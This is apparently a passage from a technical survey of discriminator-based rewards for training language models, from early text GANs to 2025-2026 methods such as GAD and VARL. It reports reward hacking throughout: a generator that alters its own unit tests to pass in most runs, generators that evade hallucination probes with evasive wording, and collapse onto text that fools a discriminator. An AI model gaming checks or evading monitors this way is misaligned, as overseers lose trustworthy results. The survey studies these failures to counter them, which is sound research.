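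The type of probe may also have mattered. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that logistic-regression probes that read the last token, or average over all tokens, were easy to evade as responses grew longer during training. Probes with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each token, were less sensitive to length. Prasad and colleagues used attention probes, while Cundy and Gleave's detector read only the last token. Length probably mattered little for Cundy and Gleave, who limited answers to 103 tokens, but an attention probe might have been harder to mislead with evasive wording.

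The additional rewards protected readability and limited easy retractions, but they did not check facts. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) adds a factual check to the reward. It trains a system that looks up documents and answers questions. The reward increases with word overlap with a known correct answer and decreases with the hallucination risk that a frozen probe estimates from attention activity. A wrong answer that the probe rated as low-risk would still lose the reward for overlap. This requires a reference answer for every question, which Prasad and colleagues did not have for their long-form answers.

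No experiment has varied these factors one at a time in the same set-up. A direct test would give Prasad and colleagues' generator a bonus for keeping an impressive but invented claim that the probes miss. If the generator then learned to evade the probes, the incentive would be the likely cause, since the probes and the training method would be unchanged.

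## Discriminators trained together with the generator

A frozen classifier keeps the same faults throughout training, so a generator that finds one can keep exploiting it. Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers instead trained the generator against a discriminator that kept learning, and rewarded the generator for texts classified as real. These generators were small recurrent networks, which large pretrained models have since superseded, but the work remains the most thorough test of what happens when the classifier is updated during training.

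### The adversarial objective

The idea comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), by Goodfellow and colleagues, and had its first successes with images. The generator and the discriminator share one objective, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

min over π, max over D: E_data[log D(*y*)] + E_π[log(1 − D(*y*))].

D(*y*) is the discriminator's probability that text *y* is real. The first average is over real texts, and the second is over generated texts. Training alternates between the two networks, and the combination is called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

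For a fixed generator, the best discriminator follows from a short calculation. If *y* has probability p_data(*y*) among real texts, it contributes p_data(*y*) log D(*y*) + π(*y*) log(1 − D(*y*)) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D(*y*) to zero gives

D*(*y*) = p_data(*y*) / (p_data(*y*) + π(*y*)).

A text that is twice as common among real texts as among the generator's therefore scores 2/3. With the optimal discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 + 2 JS(p_data, π). JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is zero only when the distributions are equal. If the discriminator were always optimal, the generator would learn to write every text exactly as often as it occurs in the real data, and every text would score 0.5.

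Real training has no such guarantee. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the proof that the game converges assumes that training can adjust each network's output directly, but in practice training adjusts weights, and each weight affects many outputs. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) adds that when the discriminator is not optimal, the generator only minimises a lower bound on the divergence. The generator can then overfit to the current discriminator, lowering the bound while the divergence stays the same.

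Even the exact Jensen-Shannon divergence penalizes missing variety only lightly. If a generator never produced the texts that make up half of the real data, and produced the rest in their original proportions, the divergence would be 0.22 nats out of a possible 0.69. Likelihood training, which teaches a generator to predict real texts, would give the same generator an infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to texts that occur. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) attributes the low diversity of GAN samples to this light penalty.

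The form of the reward matters too. With an optimal discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals p_data/π, and using this ratio as the reward gives

E_π[(p_data/π) ∇log π] = E_data[∇log π],

which is the gradient of ordinary likelihood training. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), who repeat this derivation in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, suggest that the advantage of a GAN lies in the discriminator being learned. It may generalise to texts that the training data don't cover, and so give the generator a smoother signal than the data alone.

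### SeqGAN step by step

The best-known early GAN for text is the one that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe in *SeqGAN*. They wanted to avoid exposure bias, a weakness of likelihood training. During training, the generator predicts each token after a real beginning, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. One odd word can put it in a situation that it never met in training, and the errors then accumulate. A GAN trains the generator on its own texts. SeqGAN works as follows:

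1. The generator trains on real texts by maximum likelihood.
2. The generator writes a set of texts, and the discriminator trains to separate them from real ones.
3. The generator writes a new text, one token at a time.
4. At each token, the generator completes the unfinished text *N* times at random. The discriminator scores these completions, called rollouts, and their average score becomes the value of that token. The last token needs no rollouts, because the text is already complete.
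5. A policy-gradient update raises the probability of each token in proportion to its value.
6. After one or more such updates, the generator writes as many fresh texts as there are real ones, and the discriminator trains again on both sets. The process then returns to step 3.

Rollouts help with credit assignment. If the completions of "A wonderful film and" score 0.6 on average and those of "A wonderful film and and" score 0.1, the second "and" gets much less credit than the first, even if the finished text scores well. But rollouts take a lot of computation. With ten rollouts for every token except the last, a text of 20 tokens takes 190 completions for one update.

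Yu and colleagues' main test used artificial data. A recurrent network with random weights, called the oracle, generated 10,000 sequences of 20 tokens as training data. Since the oracle defined the true distribution, they scored each generator by the average negative log-likelihood that the oracle assigned to its sequences, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, compared with 9.04 for likelihood training alone and 10.31 for random tokens. A generator trained with policy gradients on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts, scored 8.95.

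Yu and colleagues also trained SeqGAN on Chinese quatrains, paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches and folk tunes, and it scored higher on BLEU than likelihood training in all three. Seventy experts then judged whether each of 60 poems was written by a person. They attributed to people 60 percent of the real poems, 54 percent of SeqGAN's and 42 percent of those from likelihood training. Yu and colleagues concluded that SeqGAN's poems were comparable to human ones. But with only 20 poems from each source, the experts would have had little chance of noticing whether SeqGAN kept writing the same few kinds of poem.

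### Vanishing rewards, collapse and cycling

If the discriminator becomes much stronger than the generator, every generated text scores close to zero. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in their survey *Neural Text Generation* with scrambled versions of a sentence about a pen. One discriminator gives three of them scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰. The rankings are identical, but when the score itself is the reward, the second discriminator gives the generator almost no training signal. Yu and colleagues had this problem when they cut the likelihood pretraining to 20 passes over the data. The discriminator easily recognised the near-random output, and the generator then improved slowly and unsteadily.

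Several later GANs rescaled the scores. LeakGAN, which also passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator, replaced each score with a function of its rank in the batch. MaliGAN replaced each score D with D/(1 − D) and normalised the result by a running mean and variance. When D is tiny, D/(1 − D) is practically equal to D, so for bad texts most of the rescaling must come from the normalisation. Both methods can amplify noise, as can GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

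A weak discriminator causes the opposite problem. When Yu and colleagues updated the generator many times for each update of the discriminator, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator's outdated scores then became misleading. Training was stable when they retrained the discriminator before the generator could exploit it, and better still when each retraining used several new sets of generated texts. But de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had no success with five discriminator updates for every generator update.

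The generator can collapse onto a few texts, often called mode collapse, even when each new discriminator is optimal. Suppose the three completions from the earlier example have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in real text, and each network trains to its optimum before the other trains.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in real text | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Generator at the start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
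| Optimal discriminator's score | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Generator after training on these scores | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New discriminator's score | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The generator collapses onto C, the highest-scoring text. The new discriminator then gives C a lower score because it is too common, so the generator switches to A or B, which then becomes too common as well. The generator cycles among the texts without ever writing them in the right proportions. If the discriminator were instead retrained to its optimum after every small generator update, the generator's probabilities would settle at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

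Collapse is easy to find in experiments. SeqGAN tended to write short sentences, and Lu and colleagues attribute this to short sentences being easier to learn and scoring higher. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares a generator's texts with one another and is high when they repeat the same phrases. On news sentences, a GAN called TextGAN and a likelihood-trained generator both had a BLEU score of 0.133 for sequences of up to five words. But TextGAN's Self-BLEU was 0.962, compared with 0.171 for the other generator, so TextGAN was repeating nearly the same phrases.

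The evidence for cycling is weaker. Tuan and Lee (2018), in *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, report that the discriminator's score for the same reply changed frequently during training. Cycling would cause this, but so would a discriminator keeping up with an improving generator. A natural remedy for cycling is to train against earlier versions of the networks as well, so that a trick the generator has abandoned keeps scoring poorly. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried this and found no benefit.

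### Scoring every step

Tuan and Lee studied chatbots, where a single score for a whole reply can be an especially inconsistent training signal. Asked "What's your name?", a generator might reply "I'm John" or "I'm sorry". The first reply should score well and the second badly, so the shared opening "I'm" is rewarded in one case and penalised in the other. Rollouts average out these contradictions, but they took too much computation for a large set of dialogues.

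In Tuan and Lee's method, StepGAN, the discriminator outputs a number after every token and scores the whole reply by averaging these numbers. Training on real and generated replies adjusts the average, while the generator uses each number as the value of that token. Tuan and Lee justify this by proving that the average of the true token values equals, in expectation, the score of the whole reply. But the proof constrains only the average, which a discriminator could get right by putting all the information in the last number. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the separate numbers are good estimates.

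They tested it on a counting task in which all the correct answers are known. Given a row of digits, the generator picks one and writes how many digits precede it, the digit itself and how many follow it. For the row 1, 8, 3, the correct answers are (0, 1, 2), (1, 8, 1) and (2, 3, 0). The figures below are percentages. The last column is recall, the share of the correct answers that the generator found in 100 samples.

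| Training | Most probable answer correct | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 87.1 | 69.4 |
| GAN, one score per text | 88.0 | 69.9 |
| GAN, rollouts | 88.6 | 68.9 |
| MaskGAN | 90.8 | 61.3 |
| StepGAN | 90.9 | 69.5 |
| StepGAN, more weight on early tokens | 93.0 | 69.7 |

MaskGAN also scores every unfinished text, but it values a token by adding up all the scores from that point on. It became more accurate by concentrating on fewer of the correct answers, while StepGAN gained as much accuracy without losing recall. StepGAN was about twice as fast as using five rollouts per token on this task, and about five times as fast on dialogue.

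On film-subtitle dialogue, the weighted StepGAN gave stock replies such as "I don't know" less than half as often as the likelihood-trained generator. Five judges ranked its replies as more informative but found only 45 percent of them coherent with the question, compared with 51 percent for likelihood training.

### The temperature sweep

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) exposed a flaw in most of these comparisons. Lowering any language model's sampling temperature α makes its sentences more correct but also more alike, without further training. The software divides the logits by α before turning them into probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at α = 1 have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at α = 0.5, and near zero the model almost always picks the most probable token. A GAN that wrote better sentences than a likelihood-trained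 generator might therefore have achieved no more than lowering that generator's temperature would.

On the oracle test, this suspicion proved justified. The table shows the oracle's negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Generator | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

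The highest-scoring generator in the last row writes practically the same sequence every time. The test doesn't measure variety, so a generator can get the best possible score by repeating one sequence, which makes it useless. BLEU has the same defect, because a generator that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect score.

Often one generator has better quality and the other more diversity, so scoring the two separately doesn't show which generator is better. Caccia and colleagues proposed sampling from each generator at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. This gives each generator a curve, and the better generator is the one with higher quality at the same diversity. In the following figures for news sentences, the first likelihood-trained generator comes from Lu and colleagues and the second from Caccia and colleagues. The quality and diversity measures both use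 sequences of up to five words.

| Texts | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, Lu and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Likelihood training, α = 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

SeqGAN's text had lower quality and less variety than text from Lu and colleagues' likelihood-trained generator. LeakGAN's text had higher quality but less variety than that generator's, so the two were hard to compare. At a temperature of 0.8, however, the likelihood-trained generator did better than LeakGAN on both measures.

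To give adversarial training a fair chance, Caccia and colleagues also built their own GAN from the most useful features of earlier ones and tried 300 configurations. The likelihood-trained generator got a sixth as many trials but still had the better curve everywhere, on both the artificial data and news. The result also held for a second pair of measures, which don't depend on matching phrases. They measured quality by scoring the generated sentences with a language model trained on real text, and diversity by scoring real text with a language model trained on the generated sentences.

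Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias does less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training. Likelihood training outperformed GANs even on long sentences, which should have been its hardest case because errors have more time to accumulate. The best GANs in their search had long likelihood pretraining and the smallest learning rates, so adversarial training had changed them little. Adversarial training also made the generator's output less varied almost immediately, and the generator became much worse at predicting held-out text. The loss of variety made individual sentences look better, which earlier papers had mistaken for progress.

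Filtering with a discriminator did not help much either. When Caccia and colleagues kept only the sentences from a likelihood-trained generator that a discriminator rated as real, the balance of quality and variety hardly changed.

BLEU is a poor guide to quality, which weakens the comparisons that rely on it. Caccia and colleagues' generator matched the BLEU score of real news at a temperature where many of its sentences made little sense. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences produced very poor sentences but scored 20.67, compared with 20.73 for real text.

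### ScratchGAN

The best GANs stayed close to their pretrained starting point, so pretraining might have been limiting them. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind therefore trained a GAN, ScratchGAN, without pretraining. Its generator started with random weights, except for word embeddings already trained on other text.

ScratchGAN's discriminator scores the text after every token. Scoring only finished texts would have failed at once, because the discriminator can easily recognise random words. The reward for token *t* is *r*_t = 2D − 1, where D is the discriminator's score, and it lies between −1 and 1. The update for a token uses its own reward plus later ones, with a reward *k* tokens later multiplied by γ^*k*. On news sentences the best γ was 0.23, so a reward two tokens later counted for only about 5 percent of its value.

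The largest improvement came from using large batches (512 sentences for news and 768 for Wikipedia), which made the policy gradient less noisy. Regularising the discriminator, for example by randomly switching off some of its inputs, also helped substantially because it kept the discriminator from memorising the real sentences.

The main measure of ScratchGAN's output was the Fréchet embedding distance. A separate network turns real and generated sentences into lists of numbers, and the measure compares the mean and spread of the two sets. Lower is better, and a lack of variety in the generated sentences raises the distance. On news text, ScratchGAN reached 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a version of SeqGAN without pretraining. Over 50 runs with different random seeds, ScratchGAN averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run collapsed.

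ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training on this distance, but far worse on perplexity:

| Generator | Perplexity on news |
|---|---|
| Random | 5,725 |
| ScratchGAN | 154 |
| Likelihood training | 42 |

Perplexity favours likelihood training, which minimises it directly, and embedding distance favours ScratchGAN, because de Masson d'Autume and colleagues used it to choose which version of the model to keep. Scores from separate language models suggested that the likelihood-trained generator was more varied, and ScratchGAN's sentences were often ungrammatical. Adversarial training had narrowed the gap with likelihood training but did not clearly outperform it, and it needed much more tuning.

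### Passing as real with less variety

Updating the discriminator prevents the generator from exploiting the same fault permanently, as it can with a frozen classifier. If Branwen had used a discriminator, it would have trained on the repetitive folk tunes as examples of generated music, and their scores would probably have fallen within a few updates.

Variety is harder to protect because the discriminators in these experiments scored one text at a time, so a plain, correct sentence looked real however often the generator had already written it. Only retraining can lower the sentence's score, and only if the discriminator learns which features have become too common. The discriminator failed to do this in De Masson d'Autume and colleagues' early runs of ScratchGAN. The generator avoided both short and long sentences, although the discriminator should easily have learned that medium lengths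 were too frequent. Giving the discriminator an explicit signal for each token's position brought the lengths much closer to those of real news, but the generator still wrote slightly too many short sentences.

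## Discriminator rewards for pretrained language models

Wu, Brade and colleagues observe in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) that adversarial training largely fell out of favour once large language models arrived. Several groups, including theirs, returned to it in 2025 and 2026, when two of the old obstacles had shrunk. Pretrained language models already write fluent text, so a discriminator can't reject all of it as obvious nonsense, and its scores vary usefully between attempts. The discriminator can also be a pretrained language model, which has already learned the grammar, facts and code that the small networks of 2016 to 2019 had to learn from the training texts.

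What a generator learns from such a discriminator depends on which differences the discriminator can detect. If the reference texts are more accurate than the generator's and the discriminator can detect errors, the generator can raise its score by being more accurate. Improving accuracy won't raise the score if the discriminator detects only differences in style, and neither will improving anything else besides style.

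### Learning from a teacher's texts

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to behave like a larger one, the teacher. If the teacher is a commercial product, the trainer often sees only its text, not its token probabilities. The usual method is then to fine-tune the student to imitate the teacher's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a discriminator and call the result generative adversarial distillation (GAD). They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from public chat logs and trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

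The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives each answer a score, D(*x*, *y*). If *y*_T is the teacher's answer to prompt *x* and *y*_S is the student's, the discriminator's loss is

−log σ(D(*x*, *y*_T) − D(*x*, *y*_S)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss of an ordinary reward model, with the teacher's answer always in the role of the preferred text. Training has five steps:

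1. During one pass over the data, the student imitates the teacher's answers, and the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's.
2. The student writes eight answers to each prompt in a batch.
3. The discriminator scores them, and GRPO updates the student with the scores as rewards.
4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs per prompt, each made up of the teacher's answer and one of the student's.
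5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two more passes over the data.

Using the raw score as the reward avoids the vanishing rewards of early text GANs. The probabilities in the earlier example, 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰, correspond to clearly different log-odds of −23, −35 and −46, and GRPO rescales these anyway.

The pairwise loss also worked better than the usual GAN loss, which labels each text as real or generated. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.9 on the main test with the pairwise loss and 47.9 with the usual loss. One likely reason is that the pairwise loss compares answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. The usual loss requires a single threshold that separates the teacher's answers from the student's on every prompt, easy or hard.

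GPT-4o wrote an answer to each test prompt and scored the quality of the student's answer against it. The table gives these scores and the average answer length in tokens. On the same test, GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 with an average length of 329 tokens.

| Student | Score before | Score, imitation | Score, GAD | Length before | Length, imitation | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
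| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat imitation for every student. Its advantage was clearest on three sets of prompts from other sources. On these, GAD raised the Qwen students' average scores by 1.5 to 1.9 points, while imitation changed them by −0.4 to +0.2. People who compared answers from three of the students preferred GAD's more than half the time in almost every comparison, and preferred the alternative less than 30 percent of the time.

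Part of GAD's gain may come from length. Its answers were 13 to 33 percent longer than the teacher's, GPT-4o was instructed to reward "level of detail", and people also tend to prefer longer answers. A discriminator good at recognising the teacher ought to have penalised the extra length.

Caccia and colleagues' objection to earlier GANs may also apply to GAD. Chi and colleagues sampled every student at the same temperature, 0.8, and reported no measure of variety. In a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, their adversarial student concentrated on the outputs it could match well, while the imitating student spread its probability over all of them. If the same happens with real text, lowering the imitating student's temperature might achieve some of GAD's gain without further training.

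### A frozen discriminator and an updated one

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They trained a student to imitate the teacher for one pass, then trained a discriminator for two passes to tell that student's answers from the teacher's, froze it, and used it as the reward. After about 300 updates, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, four times the teacher's average. When they kept updating the discriminator, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

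The frozen discriminator was trained on answers from a student that were about as long as the teacher's, so its training data probably included no 1,300-token answers labelled as the student's. An updated discriminator trains on such answers as soon as they appear. The comparison is good evidence that updating prevents one severe fault, but the lengths in the table suggest that a milder form remained. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each student to keep partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length.

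The two models must stay roughly equal in strength. The table shows what happened to the 7-billion-parameter student when Chi and colleagues left out parts of the warm-up or used a larger discriminator.

| Training | Main test | Average of other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD, student not warmed up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD, discriminator not warmed up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
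| GAD, 14-billion-parameter discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |

Even without its own warm-up, the student did better than one trained by imitation alone, so an ordinary chat model is already close enough to GPT-5-Chat for adversarial training to work. Using an untrained discriminator gave worse results than using none. A larger discriminator did not help here. With the 3-billion-parameter student, more than doubling the discriminator's size lowered the main score from 48.9 to 47.8.

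### Counting the score only for correct answers

A discriminator rewards resemblance to the reference texts, and a program that runs tests rewards correct answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine the two in a method they call VARL. Their reward is

R(*x*, *y*) = V(*x*, *y*) D(*x*, φ(*y*)).

V is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text comes from a demonstration, usually written by a person. The function φ selects the discriminator's input, such as the final program without the reasoning that led to it. Only accepted answers are rewarded, and their reward increases the more they resemble a demonstration.

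The expected reward is the share of accepted answers multiplied by the average of D over those answers. If the discriminator is optimal, that average is

½ − ¼ Σ_*z* (ρ(*z*) − π(*z*))²/(ρ(*z*) + π(*z*)),

where *z* = φ(*y*), ρ is its distribution among the demonstrations and π its distribution among the generator's accepted answers. The average reaches its highest value, one half, only when the two distributions are equal. Damani and colleagues chose the plain probability because it lies between 0 and 1. Log-odds would be negative for a correct answer that looked machine-made, so the generator would do better to get the answer wrong and earn zero.

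They describe resemblance as secondary to correctness in this reward, but the reward multiplies the two, so a generator can make up for less of one with more of the other. A generator with 90 percent of its answers accepted and an average D of 0.2 earns 0.18, while one with 60 percent accepted and an average D of 0.4 earns 0.24.

In practice, VARL lost little accuracy. Damani and colleagues compared it with training on the verifier alone in three tasks.

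The first task was to repair faulty Python programs, with human repairs as demonstrations. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50 to 65 percent, about the same gain as training with the verifier alone. The verifier-only generator tended to rewrite the whole program, despite a prompt not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as people's. One program in the paper loses a list while sorting it and uses the wrong symbol for powers. VARL corrected only those two mistakes, while the verifier-only generator replaced the whole program with a new one that was also wrong.

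The second task was story writing. The "verifier" was a language model that accepted a story if it rated the story above a human one for the same prompt. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 percent, as judged by GPT-5.5, a different and stronger model. Training on the verifier alone produced a slightly higher win rate but made the stories much more alike. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human stories, and about 30 percent were overwritten, which was rare with every other method.

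The third task was designed to invite cheating. The generator had to combine a few numbers to reach a target and return two files, one with its solution and one with the test for that solution, so it could pass by altering the test. The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated this way in one in ten of them. When trained on the verifier alone, the generator cheated more than 96 percent of the time. With VARL it cheated 1 percent of the time, and the share of problems it truly solved rose from 20 to 60 percent. Cheating increased around step 30 of VARL training but soon disappeared, presumably because the discriminator had learned to recognize the generator's outputs by their altered tests.

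A KL penalty did not stop the cheating at either strength tried (β = 0.001 and 0.01), probably because the penalty was too small relative to the reward. If a reference model trained on these demonstrations cheats a tenth of the time, a generator that always cheats has a KL of about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 0.01 the penalty is then 0.023, while the reward for each successful cheat is 1.

Adding the two scores also worked much worse here than multiplying them. An altered test that the discriminator easily recognises still gets about 1 with a sum, which is more than an honest failure can get, but about 0 with a product. In program repair, where a small edit tends to improve both scores, the choice made little difference.

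VARL's 1 percent cheating rate is lower than theory would predict. A generator that matched the demonstrations exactly would cheat about 10 percent of the time, and an optimal discriminator would reward that cheating. Perhaps cheating became so rare after step 30 that the generator hardly ever sampled it, in which case rewarding it could not make it common again. If more of the demonstrations had contained cheating, the result might have been worse.

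Damani and colleagues also trained generators on the discriminator alone. In program repair, such a generator learned to make small edits but did not become more accurate. The discriminator started as a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model as the generator, and evidently did not distinguish working repairs from faulty ones well enough to improve the generator's accuracy.

### Keeping the two models in balance

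VARL uses several measures to counter the instability of adversarial training. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, so that its scores are informative when the generator starts learning from them. After that, it trains only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80 percent, which gives the generator time to catch up.

The discriminator also trains only on answers that the verifier accepted. Its scores for rejected answers never affect the reward. If it also trained on rejected answers, it could tell most generated answers from human ones by their mistakes, and training would do less to teach it how correct human answers differ from correct generated ones.

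To keep the generator from going back to earlier ways of fooling the discriminator, Damani and colleagues store accepted answers in two replay buffers. One holds the most recent answers, and the other holds a roughly uniform sample of all accepted answers since the start of training. Each buffer supplies half of the generated texts in each discriminator batch.

The earlier example of cycling among completions A, B and C shows what the second buffer contributes. In that example, all the generated texts used to train the discriminator came from the collapsed generator, which wrote only C, and the discriminator gave A and B the same score. If instead half of those texts come from the collapsed generator and half from an equal mixture of the generator's texts before and after the collapse, the scores are 0.62 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.38 for C. These scores still push the generator away from C,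 but A now scores below B because the generator overused A earlier.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found no benefit from training against earlier versions of their networks. Damani and colleagues compared choices of KL penalty, function φ and reward form, but did not test the buffers separately, so it isn't clear how much the buffers helped.

The choice of φ mattered a good deal for stories. When the discriminator was given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely. Damani and colleagues therefore had a language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summary. Training became more stable and the verifier's reward rose higher. However, the trainer has to decide in advance which properties matter, and the discriminator can't detect any fault that the summary omits. Damani and colleagues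 acknowledge that their engineering reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

Wu and colleagues balanced their generator and discriminator in a similar way. Their generator accompanies a live melody with chords, and its main reward measures how well the chords fit. Training on this reward led it to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. A KL penalty did not prevent this, and neither did a penalty for playing the same chord more than four times in a row. They then added −log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is the discriminator's probability that a chord sequence comes from real music. The discriminator receives the chords without the melody, so this term encourages natural progressions, while the main reward keeps the chords in harmony with the melody.

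For the first 200 steps, the discriminator trains once for every five generator updates. After that, it trains only when the adversarial reward has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three updates, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63.

In simulations, the adversarial reward restored variety without making the harmony worse. Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. They rated the adversarial system significantly higher than an earlier system, ReaLchords, for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The two systems also differed in their training data and in the use of an entropy bonus. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the discriminator made the difference, because they included a version that lacked only the adversarial reward.

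Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worried that a discriminator for reasoning would learn to recognise the writer's style, so they changed the labels. The positive examples are expert solutions and generator solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the generator's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors. Both classes contain text from both sources, so the source alone doesn't reveal the label. They say the method needs no verifier, but if the expert's answer is right, checking whether the generator's answer matches it is much the same as verifying it.

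Fanconi and colleagues' method outperformed imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, counting the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 70.1 percent right after imitation, 85.8 percent when the discriminator learned to score only the end of each solution, and 38.4 percent when it learned to score every token. With token-level scores, the learned reward more often rose without any lasting gain in accuracy. The reward is a log-odds score with no upper limit, so they clip it. They also give the discriminator extra training steps.

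| Work | Warm-up | Later training of the discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | One pass over the data, for both models | After every generator update |
| Damani and colleagues | 20 steps, discriminator only | When its accuracy falls below 80 percent |
| Wu and colleagues | 200 steps, one update per five of the generator's | When the recent adversarial reward exceeds 1.0 |
| Fanconi and colleagues | 250 steps, discriminator only | Alternating with the generator, with extra steps |

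A discriminator can also write out its judgements. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) split each mathematical solution into slices of around 320 tokens and had a language model decide whether each slice was sound. The generator's reward was the share of slices judged sound, plus 1 for a correct final answer. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, one 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.0 to 61.3 percent and an 8-billion-parameter one from 43.7 to 53.7. The comparison is with the same models before this training, so the gains include any improvement that the reward for correct answers would have produced alone.

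Liu and colleagues warn that training the two models together can itself lead to reward hacking, because the discriminator may drift towards approving everything while the generator learns to write plausible but shallow steps. So they also reward the discriminator when its verdicts match whether the final answer was correct.

### Rewarding a student for being mistaken for its teacher

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* keeps the judge fixed while training the student. The student is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is also the judge. The judge is given a question and the student's answer, and is prompted to reply 1 if it wrote the answer itself or 0 if it did not. The student's reward is log *p*, where *p* is the probability the judge assigns to 1. The student is never given an answer written by the teacher or a correct answer.

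The paper tests four domains: multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), Python programming (KodCode) and database queries in the language SQL (Spider). In each domain, the student trained with GRPO on 1,000 questions. It saw every question twice and wrote four answers each time, so a run used 8,000 answers. Separate runs compared this reward with three alternatives:

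- imitation of the teacher's answers
- the teacher's verdict on whether the student's answer was correct
- a program's verdict on whether the answer was correct.

The table shows accuracy on held-out questions in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Domain | Before | Mistaken for teacher | Imitation | Teacher's verdict | Program's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 69.0 |
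| GSM8K | 55.7 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| KodCode | 38.8 | 44.3 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Spider | 47.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 40.6 | 59.0 |

The student improved in all twelve runs, by 12.4, 13.0, 5.4 and 11.9 points in the four domains. It also got better at fooling the judge, though sometimes only slightly. The average *p* rose from 17.6 to 22.3 percent on CommonsenseQA and from 66.0 to 78.0 percent on Spider.

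The new reward finished within 3.1 points of the best method in each domain. Excluding one failed run, runs of the same method differed by up to 7.2 points, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. The failed run scored zero, which explains the low figure for the teacher's verdict on Spider. In that run, the student had started adding explanatory prose around its queries, which the scoring program couldn't parse, and the teacher's verdicts didn't discourage this. The other two runs reached 61.5 and 60.3 percent.

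Rewarding correctness also led the student to stop explaining its choices in two of the three CommonsenseQA runs with the program's verdict. It wrote only a four-token answer, though one of the two runs later recovered. When the student wrote these short answers, its four answers to a question nearly always agreed, so GRPO had little to compare.

### Correctness or formatting

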